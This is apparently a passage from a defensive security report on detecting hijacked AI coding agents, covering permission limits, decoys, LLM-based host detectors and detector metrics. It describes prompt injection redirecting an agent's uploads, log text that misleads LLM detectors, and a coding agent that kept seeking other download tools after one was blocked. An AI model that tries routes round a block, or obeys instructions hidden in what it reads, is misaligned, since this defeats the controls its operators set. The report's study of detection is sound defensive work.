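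Elastic takes the opposite approach in one of its rules. If its endpoint software raises an alert about a process that descends from a listed AI tool, the rule produces a critical alert with a risk score of 99. This gives analysts a good chance of noticing a hijacked agent. But on a network like those Sophos observed, it could also put harmless browser automation near the top of the queue.

In its analysis of the Hugging Face breach, Elastic argues that detecting outcomes, such as access to credentials or connections to unusual destinations, works better than trusting an agent's whole process tree. That is probably the right choice for serious outcomes. Some harmless activity will trigger alerts, but an attacker who hijacks the agent won't be able to rely on that trust to avoid detection. How much of a burden the extra alerts are depends on how many a security team can investigate.

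### Limiting agents and asking users

Alerts are easier to interpret when a company decides in advance what its agents may do. If no agent may open the browser's saved passwords, any attempt to open them breaks a rule, whether the agent was trying to automate a website or steal from the user.

Security companies have begun to sell such controls. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* describes policies that let administrators restrict shell commands and file access in Cursor, Claude Code and other agents. Because this is the seller's account of its own product, it is evidence that the controls exist but not that they work well.

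A limit on the result, such as blocking all downloads except those from approved sites, is harder to get around by accident than a ban on one tool. Codex looked for other tools without any hostile instruction, and it would have done the same if certutil had been banned. The limit must also apply to scripts that the agent starts. The tests of AGATE showed that a control that examines only tool requests can miss what a script does afterwards. A company could instead run the agent under a separate user account that cannot open the employee's browser data, and the operating system would then apply the same restriction to the agent's scripts.

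Limiting agents' permissions cannot remove every ambiguity, because useful agents need some dangerous permissions. A backup script, for example, has to read documents and use the network. A rule that allows uploads only to the company's storage account would distinguish the script from most thefts, but someone would have to update the rule whenever employees had a good reason to send files elsewhere.

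The user can sometimes supply the missing information, because they know what they asked the agent to do. Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* notes that coding agents normally ask before running shell commands or editing files, but users can turn these questions off. An Elastic rule alerts when someone starts an agent with the questions turned off. The setting is weak evidence of an attack because, according to Elastic, developers use it to save time. In the Sophos data, Claude Code was running with such a setting when it listed saved credentials.

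A confirmation prompt for the backup might show the number of files and their destination. An employee who had not requested an upload would have good reason to refuse. But an employee who had requested a backup would expect the prompt. They might not know what the agent had read since the request, and might approve the upload without noticing that hidden instructions had changed the destination.

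Questions also become less useful when users are asked too often. Agent Detector shows the user a notice when it finds an unapproved agent, and repeats it at every hourly scan while the agent remains. Canale and Soulis chose to inform users instead of blocking their tools, partly because blocking could push people towards personal devices that the company cannot monitor. They warn that repetition may cause notice fatigue and recommend measuring it. They add that a recorded acknowledgement does not prove that a person read the notice, because any process running under the user's account could write the same record. Alahmadi and colleagues report that professional analysts can also become desensitised after checking too many alarms. It would make sense to ask users only about a few serious actions, such as opening saved passwords or sending many files to a new destination.

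### Decoys

A defender can also plant decoys that no legitimate task should touch, such as a file with a tempting name, or a fake password or access key that raises an alert when someone tries to use it. Security researchers call these fake credentials honeytokens. Decoys do not depend on recognising the attacker's code, and they avoid much of the ambiguity of ordinary behavioural rules because nobody needs them for work.

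In practice, a decoy file gives less clear evidence. If the defender put one in the Documents folder, the theft script would read it, but so would the backup script, and a virus scanner or search tool might too. Using a decoy credential is better evidence of an attack than copying it, because a backup program has no reason to log in with the passwords it saves. But the alert may come only after the thief has taken everything else in the folder. A coding agent searching a project for a working key might also try the decoy innocently, particularly if it is as persistent as Codex was with its download.

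*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu et al., 2026) tested decoys against AI attackers on web applications. Before each attack, two language-model agents read the application's code and planned fake pages, credentials and hints that led to them. A fixed program then monitored the visitor and treated them as an attacker if they used a fake credential, opened a decoy page or sent attack code to a part of the application the planning agents had identified as risky. From then on, it sent the visitor's requests to an isolated copy of the application.

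Decoys reduced the number of applications compromised by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 from 26 of 40 to five. For ARTEX, the framework that attackers have used since August, the number fell from 20 of 40 to none, although nine of its runs against the decoys were invalid. On 20 applications not used to design the defence, ARTEX went from 15 to none. In about half of its runs against decoys, ARTEX compromised the isolated copy instead of the real application.

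The attackers had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but ARTEX still reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks with decoys. In five of those 30, it had correctly labelled another item as a decoy. An agent that recognises one decoy may therefore still be fooled by another.

The results are strong for the whole arrangement, but they do not show how much the decoys contributed, because the program could also identify an attacker from attack code sent to a risky page. Each task ran only once in each condition. The test gave each attacker a separate connection, so the program could always group requests correctly. On the open internet, an attacker who changed address or session could start again as a new visitor.

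Roh and colleagues did not test decoys on employees' computers, where the results could be quite different. An attacker new to a web application has to search for a way in and may find several decoys while searching. Malware that searches a laptop for any credentials it can find, as QUIETVAULT does, might well pick up a decoy too. But a hijacked agent told to send one named document could send it without opening anything else.

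## Language models that judge host activity in context

A hijacked agent that sends out a single document may not break any rule or touch a decoy. An analyst checking that upload would ask whose laptop it was, what had happened just before and where the document went. LLM-based detectors try to automate this check by having a large language model read host records and judge whether they show an attack. They work best when they also have a record of what is normal on the computer. Even then, they can miss many traces of an attack, and most are too slow to stop a quick theft.

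### What a model can add to a rule

A language model judging Codex's attempt to download Python with certutil could consider that python.org is the official source of Python and that the laptop belongs to a programmer. Nobody would have to write a rule for that combination.

Ciocarlie and colleagues expect models to help with security work because they can read ordinary language, process a lot of material at once and combine knowledge from several fields. Much of the useful context is in ordinary language, such as a support ticket, a company policy or a user's request to an agent, and behavioural rules can't do much with such text. They also expect models to examine every case equally thoroughly, without fatigue. Ciocarlie and colleagues offer no measurements, and tests in 2026 found that some models gave unstable answers about the same records.

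### Why a model cannot read everything

Host records are far longer than the text a model can accept at once. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that CADETS, a recording of activity on a FreeBSD host during simulated attacks, contains 32.76 million tokens (the short pieces into which a model divides text). *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models with input limits between 131,072 and about 1.05 million tokens. Even the model with the highest limit would need more than 30 requests to read the whole CADETS recording.

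Long inputs also make mistakes more likely. The 2025 paper cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was 98.1% accurate at finding a relevant passage in 1,000 tokens of text but only 69.7% accurate in 32,000 tokens. Newer models may do better, but the 2026 study still filtered its records to reduce such mistakes.

In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) spent $0.67 on an inexpensive model to investigate one day of CADETS records after a filter had discarded most of them. If investigating each computer's records cost that much, a company with 10,000 computers would pay about $6,700 a day.

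Delay matters more for prevention. In the worked example, which could be a backup or a theft, the upload began 32 seconds after the coding tool started the interpreter. A detector that collects half an hour of records and then analyzes them for several minutes can show the company what it lost, but it finishes too late to prevent the loss.

### How SHIELD narrows the records down

SHIELD, the detector that Sun and colleagues built in 2025, needs records from a period without attacks, as examples of normal activity, and records from the period under investigation. It turns each event into a line of text that gives the process and object involved, the event type, the time, the command line and any file path or network address.

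A small language model then helps find unusual periods. During training, SHIELD hides some of the words in each normal event and the model learns to fill them in. The trained model summarises each event as a list of numbers, and another program measures how far those numbers are from those of normal events. SHIELD divides the records into 30-minute windows and scores each window by averaging the scores of its most unusual 10% of events. It keeps up to three windows that score above a threshold.

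SHIELD's threshold is the average score of the normal windows, so many normal windows could exceed it. On a day without an attack, SHIELD would probably still pass something to the large model. This could matter because, in Sun and colleagues' early trials, large models given attack-free logs tended to label uncommon but normal activity as malicious. The main tests all used recordings that contained attacks, so they don't measure how often the finished system makes this mistake when there is no attack.

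The selected windows can still hold over a million events, so SHIELD merges repeated events into one line with a count and the first and last times. The large model, DeepSeek-R1 by default, picks out the most suspicious command lines. SHIELD then builds a small provenance graph around those commands by collecting the processes, files and addresses connected to them, then anything connected to those, up to a limit of 500 events.

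Next, SHIELD looks up each command in a list of command counts from the attack-free period and attaches a sample of the matches. Only exact matches count, so a familiar program with a new argument would look unfamiliar.

The final prompt combines the events, the suspicious commands and the sample of normal activity. The model has to write an account of the attack, assign each step to an ATT&CK tactic, and list the malicious processes, files and addresses. SHIELD then searches the records for those names and flags every match.

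On THEIA, a Linux recording with 123 malicious items, SHIELD caught 68 with the record of normal activity and only four without it. Removing the record made no difference on a small Windows recording, perhaps because the attackers had used well-known tools that the model could recognise by name.

### How well SHIELD performed

Sun and colleagues tested SHIELD on three collections of simulated attacks. CADETS, THEIA and TRACE come from a 2018 exercise run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. HW17, HW20 and WIN10 come from a simulated IT company. The third collection, ATLASv2, contains ten recordings of attacks on one or more hosts. The paper gives precision but not recall, so the recall figures in the table are calculated from the paper's counts of caught and missed items.

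| Recording | Malicious items | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 47 | 15 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| THEIA | 123 | 68 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| TRACE | 756 | 723 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| HW17 | 16 | 7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| HW20 | 38 | 22 | 6 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| WIN10 | 136 | 29 | 42 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

SHIELD's main strength is that it raises few false alarms. On CADETS, an older detector called Flash caught 43 of the 47 malicious items but also flagged 17,272 harmless ones. Orthrus, a more precise detector, caught 16 and wrongly flagged 15. SHIELD caught about as many as Orthrus with no false alarms, but missed two-thirds of the malicious items. In the DARPA and simulated-company tests, SHIELD was also more precise than the two other detectors, MAGIC and NodLink, though both often caught more. On ATLASv2, where it was compared with a text-based detector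 called AirTag, SHIELD's precision ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 and its recall from 0.60 to 0.93.

An analyst who learns of one malicious process can look for others, so missing an item does not always mean missing the attack. But a clean-up based on an incomplete list could leave part of the attacker's software in place.

The headline figures also combine results from different models. SHIELD's default model is DeepSeek-R1, but the figures for HW17 and HW20 match those of Sonar Reasoning Pro in the paper's detailed comparison. With DeepSeek-R1 on all three simulated-company recordings, average precision would be 0.57 instead of 0.69. A company would have to choose its model before an attack, without knowing which would do best.

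Each investigation cost between three and five cents. Analyzing the THEIA dataset, which has over nine million events, took about five minutes according to the paper's table and about seven according to its text. Neither figure includes training or preparing the logs.

In SHIELD's answer for HW20, a Windows server, the model correctly identified a malicious program that contacted a remote control server, a change that allowed remote access, an unauthorised administrator account, and tools for stealing passwords and reaching other machines. It also flagged ywm.exe, a harmless program, as malicious because someone had used certutil to download it from an outside address. The rule that blocked Codex was based on the same inference, though the surrounding attack made it more plausible here.

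A similar mistake occurred on an ATLASv2 recording. The model correctly flagged a document that started the attack, but it also flagged svchost.exe, a standard Windows process, partly because it judged the process's connections unusual. An analyst could still have used either answer, but would have had to check each flagged item separately.

### Newer models and better records of normal activity

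HIDBench, by four of the researchers behind SHIELD, tested how well newer models could detect attacks without SHIELD's training on normal records. The researchers used official reports to find each attack, then gave the model records from the attack period and from equal periods before and after it. This made the task easier in one way, because a real defender would not know when the attack took place.

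Precision depended heavily on the recording. Claude Opus 4.6 had a precision of 0.69 on CADETS, 0.86 on THEIA and 1.00 on TRACE, three recordings from DARPA's 2018 exercise. On noisier recordings from the 2019 exercise, its precision fell to 0.28, 0.21 and 0.50.

High precision again hid many misses. HIDBench reports the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four kinds of right and wrong answer. When malicious events are very rare, it is roughly

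MCC ≈ √(precision × recall)

so recall is about MCC² ÷ precision. On the 2018 THEIA recording, Opus had an MCC of 0.283 and a precision of 0.857, which implies a recall of only about 9%.

More expensive models did better on some measures. On the 2019 CADETS recording, a run cost $7.85 with Opus and $0.12 with Qwen3.6-Plus. Their precision was almost equal, but by the same calculation Opus caught about 58% of the malicious activity and Qwen about 17%. A run with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about $0.01, and fewer than 1 in 100 of its alerts were correct. Sun and colleagues conclude that current models are better suited to sorting and investigating alerts than to being the main detector. Developers have since released stronger models, which might score higher.

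ANCHOR, a system that Zheng and colleagues published in September 2026, does more to establish what is normal. A trained filter selects unusual 15-minute windows of activity and links related ones. A language model then examines the activity around one process at a time, using examples of normal activity from the same computer, rules about risky file access and earlier findings from the same investigation. The model labels each piece of activity "likely benign", "suspicious" or "highly suspicious". Only highly suspicious findings are used in later judgments, which limits the effect of doubtful early guesses.

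ANCHOR was compared with OCR-APT, a 2025 system that gives its model no record of normal activity. One of OCR-APT's published reports described 411.pkg-backup, a routine job that backs up package information, as an attacker running hidden code, gaining privileges and arranging to keep access after a restart. ANCHOR's model also labeled the job suspicious at first, but changed the label to "likely benign" when ANCHOR supplied the record of normal objects on that computer. It cleared three other routine activities in the same way.

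ANCHOR's final report on CADETS included 14 of 16 known signs of the attack, compared with seven for OCR-APT using the same model. On THEIA, ANCHOR found all seven and OCR-APT found five. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, ANCHOR still found 14 on CADETS and six on THEIA. Without the records of normal activity and the earlier findings, its CADETS score fell to seven. This suggests that this background information can matter more than a newer model, although Zheng and colleagues tested its removal on only one recording.

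ANCHOR was less reliable at explaining what each sign meant, placing only six of the 16 CADETS signs in the correct stage of the attack. The main scores measure how many known signs appear in the final report, but not how many harmless activities the report wrongly labels as malicious. The four cleared activities are encouraging, but they don't provide a false-positive rate.

These results do not show that a newer system outperforms SHIELD, because Zheng and colleagues did not compare ANCHOR with it, and HIDBench used different windows and no record of normal activity. The clearest progress in 2026 is in understanding when these detectors fail and what information helps them.

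### Fixed filters, searching agents and divided roles

SHIELD and ANCHOR use fixed procedures to choose what the model reads. A company could instead let an agent search the logs, or have several models check each other's work.

| Design | How it selects evidence | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls on a filtered window | An ordinary program applies fixed steps | Cost and input are fairly predictable | The model never receives what the filter discards |
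| Agent that queries the logs | The model chooses each search after reading the last result | It can look for a missing fact | It may search in the wrong place or stop too early |
| Several models with divided roles | One model gathers evidence and another checks it | The checker can reject an unsupported claim | It needs more calls, and the models may make the same mistake |

In ANCHOR's test on THEIA, the fixed filter missed three of ten windows that contained attack activity. In two of them, the attackers had switched to different processes and files, so the filter couldn't link the new activity to the old. The language model could not correct these misses because it never received those windows.

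An agent that can search the logs could follow such a change if it searched for it. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a workflow that starts with an alert and an overview of the logs. An investigator model then requests further searches, another model summarises the results, and the workflow ends with a verdict. It works with network alerts and text logs, but an agent could search host records in the same way. To help distinguish a backup from theft, the agent could check whether the laptop had contacted the remote address before.

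*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that investigate leads and cite individual log records as evidence. It contains 370 cases built from 56 reconstructed attacks, with 16.4 million records. When the agents had only endpoint logs instead of the full set, the share of attack actions they covered fell by just 1.6 percentage points. But for 35.5% of the actions they had covered before, they no longer cited enough evidence, although they could still have found it. Newly covered actions presumably made up for most of the loss. A company that looked only at the average would miss these changes in individual findings.

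*Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among models to prevent unsupported conclusions. An Explorer examines part of a program and proposes what it does. A Reviewer checks whether the evidence is sufficient and the reasoning consistent, and sends the work back if not. A Summarizer can use only findings the Reviewer has accepted. The researchers report better analyses than those of earlier LLM-based systems. However, Malaika examines Android app code, so the result may not carry over to host records. *ProvAgent* (2026) applies cooperating agents to provenance data.

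These studies do not compare the three designs on the same host records. A filter followed by a limited search seems most practical for a company with many computers. The filter would keep costs down, and the agent would search only when a particular fact could change the verdict. A reviewer would be worth its cost for serious accusations, especially if it had to check the original records and not just the first model's account.

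### Judging the backup or theft

Suppose SHIELD received the records of the coding tool that wrote a script, packed an employee's documents and uploaded them. The window containing this activity might rank among the three most unusual, since the script read many documents and contacted an outside address. It might not rank that high if the employee's agent often did such jobs.

Even if the window got through, the next step could fail. SHIELD chooses its starting evidence from command lines alone, and the command here might contain only the names of an interpreter and a script, with nothing about documents or uploads. On THEIA, 50 of the 55 items that SHIELD missed involved a command that gave only a program's path. The model might therefore miss the script, and SHIELD would then have no starting point for collecting the reads and the upload around it.

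If the model did select the command, SHIELD would add the documents, the archive and the remote address. The list of normal commands wouldn't help much, because the agent had only just written the script. The final prompt would describe an unfamiliar script that collected documents, sent them to a remote address and disappeared. The model might understandably call this theft, but the backup would produce the same description.

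ANCHOR might have trouble for a different reason. If its model labels some activity "suspicious" and any object involved has no record of normal use, ANCHOR automatically raises the label to "highly suspicious". A new script could easily be such an object. ANCHOR also reduces each remote address to "internal" or "external" in its records of normal network use, which would hide the difference between the company's storage provider and an attacker's server. A separate record of individual objects might preserve that difference.

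The table sets out how further facts should change the verdict.

| Added fact | Effect on the verdict | If the fact is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket says the employee is returning the laptop and needs a backup | A backup becomes more likely if the time and destination match | The upload has no known business reason, but many legitimate jobs have no ticket |
| The company controls the storage account that received the archive | A backup becomes much more likely | A familiar provider is weak evidence, because a thief may use the same one |
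| The employee asked for the documents to go to that account | The upload fits the request | The model has to guess the purpose |
| The employee asked only for a summary of a web page | Theft becomes much more likely | The upload may look like an ordinary part of the agent's work |

The request and the destination are most useful together. A request for a backup does not show that an upload is safe, because hidden text may have later caused the agent to send the archive elsewhere. Ordinary theft is unlikely if the company controls the destination, although an attacker who has also broken into the storage account could still collect the files.

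A system such as AgentSight could supply the request when the user's own agent did the work. If an attacker ran the agent, the detector would have to rely more on which process or login started the upload and whether any employee had a reason for it.

When these facts are missing, the detector should report that it can't tell a backup from a theft, because a detector limited to "attack" or "no attack" will sometimes have to guess. It should also report which fact would settle the question. For example, it could prompt the employee to confirm the storage account.

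### Wrong explanations and unstable answers

A clear explanation can make a guess look better supported than it is. OCR-APT's account of the package-backup job gave every step a purpose, but the attack it described had not happened. SHIELD's tests would not reliably expose this kind of error. Sun and colleagues measured how similar in meaning SHIELD's accounts were to the official ones, and the average score was 0.66. An account that includes steps that never took place can still be similar to the official one because both describe a web server attack.

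Qian and colleagues worry about a related problem, where a model finds something suspicious and concludes more than the evidence supports. In their example, an Android app reads incoming text messages and later sends them over the internet. The permission to read messages is not evidence of theft, because legitimate messaging apps need it too. An analyst has to connect the messages to the later upload. A model that flagged the app for the permission alone would be right in this case, but it would also flag harmless apps that have the same permission.

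The same can happen with host records. For one attack in HIDBench, DeepSeek's list of indicators included the system folders /etc, /var and /dev, which many harmless programs use. Sun and colleagues consider such inferred evidence useful for finding hidden attacks but acknowledge that it can also implicate harmless activity. A test that scores only the final verdict would not detect this problem. Nie and colleagues make the same point about security agents in general, and conclude from their review that agents can now act but people cannot yet properly audit their behaviour.

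If a model has to cite the record of each file read and upload it reports, an ordinary program can check that those records exist and contain the names and times the model gave. This would catch an invented upload, but a person or another model would still have to decide whether a real upload was malicious.

Asking a model for the same judgment several times and combining the answers can make its results more stable. In HIDBench, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek were close to random guessing with one answer but became competitive with three combined, while Opus was fairly stable with one. Using five or seven answers added little. Combining answers can't correct an error that a model makes every time, and three answers cost about three times as much as one. Asking a model to review its own answer was less dependable. It raised GPT-5.2's overall score but lowered Claude's.

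### Text that misleads the detector

An LLM-based detector reads text that an attacker may have written, such as file names, commands and code comments, and may mistake some of it for instructions. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this general weakness "instruction boundary collapse".

Defenders can label all log text as untrusted data and treat any passage addressed to an AI system as a warning sign, as one of CAIRN's filters does. They can also limit the harm from a misled model by not letting it close alerts or run commands on its own, and by keeping ordinary behavioural rules running alongside it. None of these measures guarantees that the model will ignore misleading text.

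SHIELD still performed well under a different kind of interference, in which the researchers added 4,000 false events to CADETS to make malicious activity look more normal. It caught 14 malicious items instead of 15 and raised three false alarms instead of none. The false events did not try to give the model instructions, so this test does not measure that risk. Zheng and colleagues assume that nobody manipulates ANCHOR's model, so their results do not measure it either.

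## How detectors are tested, and what the figures mean

Published figures for SHIELD and for a set of behavioural rules might not measure the same thing. One test may count every malicious file, while another records only whether the detector noticed the attack at all. Attacks are also far more common in most tests than on a real network, which makes alerts look more reliable than they would be in use.

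### What testers count

Every case in a test is either malicious or benign, and the detector either flags it or doesn't. A true positive (TP) is a malicious case that the detector flags, and a false positive (FP) is a benign case that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a malicious case that it misses, and a true negative (TN) is a benign case that it leaves alone. The main measures are ratios of these counts:

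- precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)
- recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)
- false-positive rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN)

These ratios don't measure detection delay, which is the time between the first malicious action and the alert. In the backup-or-theft example, the script began reading documents at 10:00:11 and uploaded the archive at 10:00:32, so a detector had 21 seconds to stop the upload. For theft, the share of attacks that a detector flags before any data leaves would be more useful than the average delay.

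The ratios also depend on what counts as a case. Suppose 100 laptops run 50,000 processes in a day, and an attack on one laptop involves 20 of those processes. A detector flags two of the 20, plus one harmless process on each of eight other laptops.

| Unit | Malicious cases caught | Benign cases flagged | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 2 of 20 | 8 of 49,980 | 20% | 10% | 0.016% |
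| Laptop | 1 of 1 | 8 of 99 | 11% | 100% | 8.1% |
| Whole attack | 1 of 1 | No natural count | Depends on how alerts are grouped | 100% | Undefined |

A seller could truthfully advertise 100% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.016% by taking the figures from different rows.

Real detectors show similar gaps. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) re-tested several detectors that learn what is normal in a provenance graph and flag departures from it. On CADETS, a detector called Velox had an average precision of 0.88 over five runs. Its F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, was 0.007. Together, these figures imply that it caught well under 1% of the malicious processes. But it scored 0.87 on attack detection precision, a measure that gives full credit for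 an attack if the detector correctly flags any part of it.

Both scores are defensible. A single correct alert can be enough to start an investigation, so the higher score is relevant to a team that wants to know whether it is under attack. To clean up afterwards, the same team would need to find the other malicious processes, and Velox would leave nearly all of them for an analyst to identify.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

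In a hypothetical company, employees run 200,000 agent sessions a day, and attackers control two of them. The company's detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day, it catches 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 malicious sessions and flags 199,998 × 0.001 ≈ 200 benign ones. Its precision is therefore 1.9 ÷ 201.9, or just under 1%.

In general, if a fraction b of all cases is malicious (the base rate), recall is r and the false-positive rate is f, then

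precision = br ÷ (br + (1 − b)f)

When the base rate b is very small, precision depends mostly on how the false-positive rate f compares with it. Catching both attacks every day would raise the company's precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. To reach 50%, the detector could flag no more than 1.9 benign sessions a day, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 105,000. A precision of 90% would require a rate of about 1 in 950,000.

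Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector judges correctly, is almost useless here. In the example, only 1 in 100,000 sessions is malicious, so a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.999% accurate. The absence of an alert is also less informative than it seems. Only about 1 in 2 million sessions that the example detector left unflagged would be malicious, but malicious sessions were already rare before any were checked.

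*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) shows how false alarms can outnumber correct alerts even when a detector rarely misclassifies harmless records. Its example is a small office whose computers produce a million records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even a detector that caught every malicious record would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be right. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be right. Axelsson acknowledged that the number of intrusions was an assumption, but his conclusion holds whenever attacks are rare. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a proportional increase in attacks. Coding agents seem likely to have the same effect.

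Axelsson believed that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would learn to ignore every alert, even if there were few enough to check. In the agent example, there would also be too many for one person to check. At ten minutes each, 202 alerts a day would take almost 34 hours, so finding the two attacks would take more than four full-time analysts.

A second detector could check the alerts from the first. If a language model dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, the company would have two false alarms and 1.7 true ones a day, a precision of 46%. This is a good argument for using expensive models to sort alerts, but the calculation assumes that the model can recognise the benign sessions that the first detector flagged. If many of those sessions behave just like attacks, and the model has only the same records, it may make the same mistakes.

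Measurements from a technology company suggest that 0.1% is an optimistic false-positive rate for detectors that learn what is normal. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five such detectors on data from the company's security services, which cover about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux users. When benign activity changed often, three of the five had false-positive rates above 23%. The researchers found a way to reduce the rate from about 25% to about 10%, or one harmless item in ten, which cut the manual work by two-thirds.

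In one test, on a Windows machine set up for the purpose, a detector called Kairos caught 42 of 44 malicious items. It also flagged 2,821 harmless ones, so only about 1.5% of its alerts were for malicious items.

Kairos still had an AUROC of 0.94 in that test. AUROC, a common summary measure, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Orthrus had the best AUROC in the same test, 0.97, but caught only one of the 44 malicious items at its normal alert threshold.

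When the base rate of attacks is low, a detector can have a high AUROC and still give poor results. Guerra and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.997 for the detector MAGIC on TRACE, which means that, on average, only 0.3% of benign processes looked more suspicious than a malicious one. But 0.3% of 200,000 benign processes is 600, so an analyst who started with the most suspicious would, on average, have to review 600 benign processes before reaching a given malicious one. At its chosen threshold, MAGIC detected none of the malicious processes in TRACE.

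### What a small test can establish

A perfect score on a few cases is weak evidence. Agent Detector, the tool that Canale and Soulis built to find unapproved agents, raised no false alarms on nine benign programs. If its true false-positive rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in nine independent cases is (1 − p)⁹. The usual two-sided 95% exact confidence interval includes every rate up to the one that makes this chance 2.5%:

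(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.34

So the tool could still flag about a third of such programs in the long run. By the same method, catching all 12 agents is consistent with a true recall as low as 74%. AgentSight recognised the only attack in its published tests, which is consistent with a recall as low as 2.5%.

The table shows how many benign cases a detector would have to pass without a false alarm to bring the upper limit down to a given rate.

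| Upper limit on the false-positive rate | Benign cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36 |
| 1% | 368 |
| 0.1% | 3,688 |
| 1 in 105,000 | About 387,000 |

The last row shows the rate at which half of the company's alerts would be right. The company would produce enough sessions to test for that rate in about two days, but a laboratory would struggle to stage that many. A single false alarm during the test would increase the number needed.

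These calculations also assume that the cases are independent and resemble those in actual use. Five runs of one program, as in the test of Agent Detector, are not five independent cases. A million sessions from programmers would be poor evidence of how well a detector would work in an accounts department.

### The recordings behind most published scores

Researchers most often test provenance-based detectors on recordings from DARPA, including those from its Transparent Computing programme. The CADETS, THEIA and TRACE recordings come from the programme's third exercise, in 2018. In 2020, DARPA released recordings from the fifth exercise and a separate collection called OpTC. In these exercises, one team attacked computers set up for the purpose while sensors recorded the activity. OpTC covers a large network and a long period without attacks, and it contains both host and network records,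 but it has known problems (Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud, 2025, *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC*).

All these recordings predate coding agents. The attacks came from people using tools prepared in advance, and the benign activity contains no agent that writes scripts, installs packages and retries after errors. A detector could therefore do well on the recordings without having to distinguish an attacker from a benign coding agent.

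The recordings also have weaknesses that affect the detection of human attackers. Since 2025, several research groups have re-examined the scores based on these recordings.

#### Labels

DARPA described its attacks in reports, but somebody still has to decide which of the recorded processes, files and connections were malicious. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, identify three shortcuts that researchers have taken:

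- labelling everything within two steps of a known malicious item in the graph;
- labelling a whole batch of events as malicious if an attack occurred during it;
- labelling everything that descends from the attack's starting point.

In the theft example, the first shortcut would start from the script process, reach the documents in one step and the word processor that had saved them in the next. The word processor would then count as malicious, and flagging it would count as a correct alert. The third shortcut would be particularly misleading for a hijacked agent. If the coding tool were the starting point, every test or package installation it ran later in the day would count as part of the attack.

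Bilot and Pasquier's team checked the DARPA recordings by hand and found between 41 and 123 malicious items in each, where earlier studies had labelled thousands. Relabelling alone can turn a detector's apparently correct alerts into mostly false alarms. If a detector flagged 1,000 items in one recording, and earlier studies had labelled them all malicious, at most 123 would be correct under the new labels.

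Guerra and colleagues labeled processes differently, treating a process as malicious if it lay on a path from the start of the attack to its final effects. They did not score processes that descended from the attack but did not lead to those effects, because DARPA's reports are too vague to show whether they were part of it. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, but an analyst would still have to decide what to do about the doubtful processes.

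#### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a detector benefits during testing from information that it would not have in use. A company can't tune or train a detector on an attack that hasn't happened yet, but a researcher might try many alert thresholds on the test recording and report the best one, or let the detector learn the vocabulary of file names from the test period.

Orthrus had a less obvious form of leakage. It sorted the items above its threshold into two groups and reported the more suspicious one, a step that requires all the scores from the test period. Guerra and colleagues turned this step off. They set each trained detector's threshold at the highest score of any benign item in a separate set of recordings, and used the final period only for testing.

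Detectors based on language models have another possible source of leakage. The DARPA attacks and many analyses of them have been public for years, so a model's training data may include descriptions of the attacks it is tested on. A good score on an old recording would then partly measure memorization. Testing on unpublished attacks avoids this problem.

Scores can also vary by chance, because training starts from random values. On CADETS, Orthrus had an average precision of 0.60 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.55. Three runs scoring 1 and two scoring 0 would produce those figures. A paper that reported only one run could have made the detector look much better or much worse than its average.

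#### Simple baselines

Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, rebuilt eight published detectors within one framework and found that a small neural network, Velox, matched or beat the best of them on five of seven DARPA recordings. Velox uses the text that describes two items, such as a command line and a file path, to predict what kind of action links them, without analysing the shape of the graph. It treats a poor prediction as a sign of something unusual.

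Guerra and colleagues also tested a simple detector that listed the name and path of every program run during the training period and flagged any process not on the list. At the chosen thresholds, it had the highest F1 score on all four recordings they used, mainly because the more elaborate detectors caught so little. Its scores were still poor, ranging from 0.006 to 0.27.

The list does well on these recordings when attackers run programs with unfamiliar names, but it would miss many of the attacks this report covers. When a coding tool starts Python to run a new script, the running program's name and path are Python's. Python has probably run before, so the list would not flag a theft by the script. It would flag a harmless new program that the agent compiled. Guerra and colleagues also tried flagging unfamiliar command lines, which generally caught more malicious processes but raised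 many more false alarms. The false alarms would probably be worse on a programmer's laptop, where agents write new command lines all day.

Elaborate detectors did poorly partly because some of the recordings lack details that a detector could learn from. CADETS contains only 130 different command strings for almost 225,000 processes, and commands such as sleep and top make up much of the total. FiveDirections, another recording from the 2018 exercise, has a command line for only 3.1% of its processes. THEIA is much more complete, and was the only recording on which the team's own graph-based model, Theseus, clearly outperformed the other trained detectors.

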